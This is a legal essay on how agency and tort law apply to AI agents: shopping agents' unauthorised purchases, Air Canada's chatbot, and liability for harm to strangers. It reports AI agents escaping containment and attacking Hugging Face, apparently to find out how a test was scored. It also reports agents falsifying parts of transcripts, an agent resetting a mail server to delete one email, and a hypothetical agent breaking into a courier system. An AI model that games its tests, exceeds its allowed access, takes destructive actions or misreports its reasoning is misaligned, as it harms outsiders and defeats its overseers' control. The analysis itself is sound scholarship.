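In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* reported that an AI agent had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs for him. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, released the month before. It shops by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser as a person would.

Whether an AI agent's purchase is unauthorised depends on what the user asked for. If she says "buy me some eggs" and names no price, an expensive dozen is probably a bad purchase but an authorised one. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning and picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The assistant likely had implied authority to do so. But if the user asked the agent only to find cheap eggs, nothing in her request authorises it to buy them.

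If a user asked only for a search, and a court treats the program as her agent, section 161 probably doesn't make her pay for a purchase. The section applies to general agents, and a program used for a single task is a special agent. Even if the program runs searches for her every week, the section covers a purchase only if buying *usually accompanies* searching. It doesn't when a person is asked to compare prices, but the custom for shopping programs is still forming, much as it was for singers at tone tests in *Kidd*.

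If the program does her grocery shopping every week and buys eggs after she tells it "no eggs this time", the case is the same as the sugar case. Eggs are a normal part of a grocery order, so under section 161 she owes the money despite the ban if the shop reasonably believed the program had authority.

That proviso causes trouble because a shop dealing with a program like Operator may not know that there is an agent at all. It sees an order from the user's account and assumes she placed it herself. Sections 194 and 195 don't help, since they cover hidden principals. Here the shop knows the customer but not that she has an agent, a situation none of these sections describes. A court would probably have little difficulty holding her to an order placed through her own account with her own card, and UETA would support it. Sections 194 and 195 would matter if the program bought on credit in some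 other name. The hidden user would then have to pay for whatever was usual in the transactions she had authorised.

Under the 2006 rules, the user is worse off in one respect. Suppose the program identifies itself to the shop as her shopping assistant and then pays with her card. The shop can see that she gave the program her card and login, and can reasonably infer that it may buy. The shop can't see that she told it only to search. This looks like apparent authority under section 2.03, which could bind her even for the search-only request, where section 161 probably would not. The wider definition of "manifestation" was supposed to make inherent agency power unnecessary, but here it extends her liability further than that doctrine would.

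Desai and Riedl would prefer that the shop know the agent's limits in advance. Online sellers often deal with other software through APIs, interfaces that accept only certain kinds of request, and an AI agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation. A seller's system could require each program to state whom it acts for and the limits of its authority. A shop that received "search only" or "maximum $15" would have notice of those limits, and neither Restatement would make the user pay for an order that exceeded them. This solution is better than either Restatement's rules, but it works less well for a program that uses the same web pages as human customers.

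### Ten thousand eggs

Suppose a household's shopping program orders 10,000 eggs. That is not a usual part of feeding a household, so sections 161, 194 and 195 do not apply. There is no apparent authority either, because no seller could reasonably believe that a family had authorised the order. The result is the same under section 2.06(2) if the user is hidden. Lindley argues in *Delegated Contract Formation* that no contract forms without actual or apparent authority.

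The test is whether a purchase ordinarily goes with the agent's particular job. An order for 10,000 eggs might be ordinary for a bakery's purchasing program. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office shop, built around a fridge of snacks and drinks, and Claude began to hoard tungsten cubes, which have little to do with that job.

A seller left with 10,000 eggs after an unauthorised order could sue a human agent for claiming authority he didn't have. It cannot sue a program, so it has good reason to argue that the program was a tool rather than an agent, and that the order was therefore the user's own. The user would then want to argue that the program was an agent, since agency law protects her from unusual orders. Inherent agency power benefits the seller when purchases are small and ordinary, but when they are absurd, the user may be better off under agency law than without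 it.

Melvin Eisenberg's test, which asks whether the principal should have foreseen the disobedience, could give a different result. A user who saves her card details with a program can foresee that it may buy something when asked only to search, so she would probably have to pay for the dozen eggs. The order for 10,000 is harder to decide. She may never have imagined that exact order, but warnings about runaway purchases are common. Jonathan Zittrain, for instance, has described an AI agent ordering a thousand pizzas. If it is enough to foresee that the program might buy far too much of something, she has to pay for all 10,000 eggs.

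Eisenberg's test doesn't need a settled custom, so it suits a new kind of agent. But the result depends on how generally one describes the mistake, and AI agents make so many odd mistakes that a general description would cover nearly all of them. Kolt raises a related doubt from the other direction when he questions whether liability for harm should be limited to foreseeable consequences when the agent is so unpredictable. Section 161 avoids the difficulty because it depends on what is normal in the trade, which a seller can judge better than what the user had in mind.

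### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

Rasmusen (2004) argues on economic grounds that the loss from a mistaken contract should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and the other need not waste money on a worse one.

Suppose a shopping program gets one order in 50 wrong, and each mistake costs $20. The user can prevent these mistakes by confirming each order before it goes through, which takes a few seconds of her time, worth 5 cents. The seller can prevent them by contacting the user, which costs $2. Assume that either check catches every mistake.

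| For 1,000 orders (invented figures) | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks: 20 mistakes at $20 | $400 |
| The user confirms every order at 5 cents | $50 |
| The seller enquires about every order at $2 | $2,000 |

If the law puts the loss on the user, she will confirm her orders and the total cost will fall from $400 to $50. If it puts the loss on the seller, the seller won't enquire, because enquiring would cost $2,000 and the mistakes cost only $400. It will absorb the mistakes and probably raise its prices. So the user should bear the loss. This also partly answers Fishman's point that a seller can check with the principal first, because in this example checking costs the seller forty times what it costs the user.

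If the seller can check for less than 5 cents, for example because its system can read the program's spending limit automatically, the seller should instead bear the loss when it doesn't check. If mistakes become rarer than one in 400, confirming every order costs more than it saves, so neither side should do it, and the rule only determines who bears the occasional $20 loss.

An unusual order can also change who should bear the loss. Suppose a mistake like the 10,000 eggs happens once in a million orders and costs $2,000. Confirming a million orders to catch it would cost the user $50,000, but the seller can see at once that the order is strange and check it with one $2 enquiry. This supports the exception for unusual acts in both Restatements. The support is weaker for software than for human agents, because a user can often set a program, at almost no cost, to ask her only about orders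 above, say, $100. If that setting is easy to find and reliable, she may be the least-cost avoider even for 10,000 eggs, and she would then be liable under Rasmusen's principle but not under section 161.

### When a business's chatbot makes the promise

Sometimes the AI agent works for the seller and the customer is the third party. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could get a discount that was not available, and the airline refused to give it. The customer took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found for the customer.

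The tribunal in *Moffatt* decided the case in tort, as negligent misrepresentation, though people often cite it as if it had made the company keep its chatbot's promise. TinyFish stresses that the case was not about contract formation. The customer won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the customer lost money by relying on its answer. Someone who was promised the same discount but had not yet bought a ticket would have lost nothing by relying on the promise, and would need a contract claim to get the lower fare. The decision is Canadian, so American courts need not follow it.

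An American court willing to treat the chatbot as an agent would hardly need inherent agency power for that contract claim. An airline that puts a chatbot on its own website to answer questions about fares is clearly telling customers that they may rely on the answers, which gives the chatbot apparent authority. Section 161 would lead to the same result, since quoting discounts is a usual part of customer service. Neither doctrine would bind the airline to a promise that no reasonable customer could believe, such as free flights for life.

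A wrong price is harder for a business to disown when it is low but believable. Desai and Riedl imagine sales software that sells a product for half its value. A customer could easily take that price for a promotion, and under either rule the business would probably have to honour the sale. Some businesses honour wrong prices without being sued. Desai and Riedl mention a company, described in the *New York Times* in April 2026, whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. Its chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

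## When an AI agent harms someone who never dealt with it

Section 8A of the Restatement (Second) protects people who deal with an agent and also strangers "harmed by" him, such as a pedestrian run over by the grocery's delivery driver. An AI agent can also harm strangers, for instance by damaging their computer systems, and they need somebody to sue.

### What strangers had in 1958 and what they have now

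Respondeat superior, the employer's liability for employees' torts, is much older than section 8A. In the Restatement (Second), Seavey classified it as inherent agency power, alongside the grocery owner's liability for the forbidden sugar. The new label made little difference to the pedestrian, who could already sue the owner. It mattered more to Seavey, who taught torts and had predicted in 1934 that liability without fault would spread. DeMott points out that it has not.

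Section 219(2)(d) went further than respondeat superior because it could make an employer liable for a tort outside the scope of employment if the agency relationship had helped the employee commit it. For example, the driver might learn a customer's alarm code on his rounds and burgle her house on his day off. The burglary is outside the scope of his employment, but his job helped him commit it by giving him the code. At the American Law Institute's 1956 meeting, Philip Mechem complained of "some exaggeration" in this section and wanted to limit it to torts that an agent commits with apparent authority.

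The Restatement (Third) comes close to what he asked for. It keeps respondeat superior in sections 2.04 and 7.07. Section 7.08 adds liability for torts that an agent commits or conceals by means of apparent authority, as when a manager defrauds a customer in the grocery's name. But the Restatement (Third) rejects liability based only on the fact that the job helped the wrongdoer commit the tort. DeMott thinks an exception may be justified where an employer gives an employee power over important parts of a vulnerable person's life, and cites a 2009 case against an assisted-living business. The idea also remains part of American law on harassment by supervisors. An employer can sometimes escape liability for such harassment, in part by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent it.

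Reviving inherent agency power would therefore add little for strangers. They can still rely on respondeat superior, and section 7.08 mainly helps people who dealt with the agent. A revival could restore only section 219(2)(d), which makes a principal liable if the agency relationship helped the agent commit the tort. That test would work badly for software. A human employee's job may or may not help him commit a burglary, so the test limits the employer's liability. But an AI agent has a computer to run on only because someone put it to work, so the relationship helps it commit every tort, and the test would set no limit. There may be good reasons to make principals pay for everything their AI agents do, but a rule written for human employees is an odd way to do it.

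### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the AI evaluator METR, concluded that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

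Like the pedestrian, Hugging Face did not rely on any appearance of authority, so section 7.08 does not help it. Its best claim in agency law would be respondeat superior, which requires a principal who counts as an employer, an act within the scope of employment, and a tort by the agent.

OpenAI is clearly the principal here. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI developed, deployed and used the model itself. It also had an employer's right to control the work, since it chose the tools and the testing environment and was entitled to stop the test. That right is enough, even though OpenAI failed to keep the agents contained.

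Scope of employment is harder to determine. Under section 7.07, an employee acts within the scope of employment when he does assigned work or follows a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. He acts outside it when he follows an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Disobeying an order does not by itself take him outside the scope of employment. If the delivery driver disobeys orders by speeding to finish his round, the grocery is still liable to the pedestrian.

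OpenAI assigned its models to hack, but only inside the test. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, wrote that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI could argue that the attack served none of its purposes, because it ran the test to find out what its models could do and would learn nothing about that from a pass obtained by tricking the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

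On the other hand, the agents had tasks to pass and no private business of their own. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. A salesman who forges orders to meet his quota is in a similar position. He knows that his employer forbids the forgeries, and they are worthless to her, but he is still trying to hit the target she set. This comparison favours Hugging Face, but only slightly, because a court could instead compare the agents to an employee who cheats in an exam for his own benefit.

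Some courts ask instead whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the employer's activity. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened valves and damaged the dry dock where the ship lay. The court held the government liable even though he was not trying to serve it. Under this approach Hugging Face's case is strong, because an attack on an outsider is a characteristic risk of setting thousands of capable AI agents to practise hacking.

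The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for an employee's tort, and an employee commits a tort by breaking a duty that the law places on him. The law places no duties on software, so on a strict view OpenAI's agents committed no tort for which OpenAI could be vicariously liable.

A court could get round this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. *Law-Following AI* makes a similar comparison when it warns that AI agents will become more capable of actions ["that would be illegal if performed by humans"]. For a break-in the answer is plainly yes, but many torts also depend on what the wrongdoer intended. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can attribute an AI agent's conduct to somebody without first deciding whether the agent is a legal person, and they propose factors for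 deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional. An agent's written reasoning would be obvious evidence of intent, but it is not wholly reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

If a court won't take that step, it has to treat the agents as tools. That could make a shopper pay for 10,000 eggs, but in tort it usually helps the user. When a tool injures someone, the victim normally has to show that the user was careless or that a rule of strict liability (liability without fault) applies. So OpenAI, unlike the shopper, would want its agents treated as tools.

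### California's suit

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the company's own decisions rather than relying on respondeat superior. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

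The state alleges unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about safety, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires the state to prove that software committed a tort or acted within the scope of employment, but the state must prove that OpenAI itself did something wrong. Under respondeat superior, by contrast, OpenAI could be liable even if its safeguards had been excellent.

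The record of earlier incidents may therefore matter a great deal. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected agents to get out, though incidents that came to light after July would not show what it knew beforehand. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This is a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it is a poor defence on foreseeability because OpenAI is one of the labs that would have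 known about the problem.

The suit may do little for Hugging Face. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, but it might count differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of dealing with the attack.

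### When nobody could have foreseen the act

California can point to warnings, but a stranger has a harder case when there were none. Suppose a florist uses an AI agent to schedule her deliveries. To free up a van, the agent gets into the courier company's system and cancels a hospital's booking, and the hospital's medicines spoil. Assume the florist and the developer were both careful, and no one had ever seen an agent do anything like this.

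Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would make respondeat superior the main rule for such accidents. She compares AI to an agent rather than a product, an animal or an "electronic person", and argues that the resulting liability would compensate victims while letting the industry keep developing. The rule makes the employer strictly liable, so the florist's care would be no defence. The agent was scheduling the florist's deliveries, as she had asked, so the hospital would have a good argument that she should pay.

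This works only if courts can tell when an AI agent has left the scope of its employment. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the usual signs are missing. Courts look for signs such as drunkenness or a personal motive, and software has neither. Courts might conclude that an AI agent never leaves the scope of its work, which would make the principal liable for everything, or they might invent a new limit. *Bushey* offers one possible limit, but the characteristic risks of a new kind of agent are hard to identify until it has been in use for some time.

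Cheong and colleagues object more generally to treating AI agents as legal agents. A human agent owes duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and keeps to them partly for fear of losing money, reputation or freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the threat of liability cannot make it behave better. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

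That is a good reason not to sue the software, but a weaker reason to spare the principal. Respondeat superior has never depended on deterring the driver. It gives the employer a reason to hire carefully, supervise and maintain the van, and it gives the pedestrian someone who can pay. Cheong and colleagues accept this, since they say liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. The AI agent's lack of money even strengthens the case for a broad rule of liability for principals. A victim can still sue a human employee who goes off on his own business, but may have nobody to sue if a court decides that an AI agent has done so.

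In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that if liability depends on intention, and AI agents have none in the human sense, people might escape liability by using software to do what they would otherwise have to do themselves. They would apply objective standards, which assess the actor's conduct rather than its intentions. For the Hugging Face break-in, this avoids having to decide what 700 agents intended.

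The proposal settles much less in the florist's case, because negligence and strict liability are both objective standards. The hospital loses under negligence if reasonable people could not have foreseen the cancellation, but it may well win under strict liability. Anyone who adopts the proposal still has to choose between the two, and that choice determines who pays for the spoiled medicines. Gervais and Nay would also dispute the proposal's starting point. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and a rule that ignored such conduct would make it harder to treat a deliberate attack more severely than an accident.

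The florist may be the wrong defendant. She chose the task, but she can't retrain the model or see most of what shaped its behaviour. She probably doesn't control the manner and means of its work as an employer does. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent but incomplete and largely hidden influence over what an AI agent does for its user. She argues that present agency law can't deal with them properly and should change so that it can. Her argument is strongest in a case like the florist's. It adds nothing to the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was already the principal.

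But influence is a matter of degree, and several companies, as well as the florist, may shape what the agent does. If each is partly a principal, the hospital could face several defendants who all blame one another. Unless a rule lets the hospital recover in full from any of them and leaves them to divide the loss, adding principals might only make its lawsuit longer.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would hold the developer liable under ordinary tort and product liability law, with some adjustments. He thinks AI is much more like a traditional product than most scholars assume. Causation is also hard to prove in medical malpractice, for instance, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. His most useful proposal for the hospital is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law generally makes a manufacturer strictly liable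 for such a defect, while a claim about bad design usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative was available. If poor data caused the cancellation, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

But the hospital would have to trace the cancellation to the data. An agent might do the same thing after training on excellent data, if the training had rewarded it for getting deliveries out by any means. Herbosch also limits his analysis to "weak" AI, which performs specific, targeted tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face don't easily fit that category. Product liability also normally applies to products that a business sells or distributes, and OpenAI had not released the prototype, so Hugging Face would probably have to rely on negligence instead.

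*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) also examines how far existing tort doctrines can deal with AI. Under one of them, market share liability, manufacturers of a harmful product share the loss in proportion to their sales when the victim cannot prove whose product hurt him. This might help a stranger who knows that an AI agent harmed him but not whose agent it was. But it would be unfair if one developer's agents were much more dangerous than another's, because sales would then be a poor measure of the risk each had created.

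A narrower rule in California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the florist's case, this would apply to both her and the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 316, the bill that added the section, in October 2025, as the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

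The statute may change few results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence. It cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt, and stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, and the final text expressly allows evidence on all three subjects.

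The florist cannot argue that the AI acted by itself, but she can still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen what it did, which may be enough to defeat a negligence claim. Under respondeat superior, the hospital would not have to prove that she was careless, but she could argue that the cancellation was outside the scope of the agent's work. It is unclear whether section 1714.46 would bar that argument. It is much like the forbidden defence, since an employee on an independent course of conduct has, more or less, acted autonomously. But the hospital has to prove scope of employment, and the statute does not relieve it of that burden.
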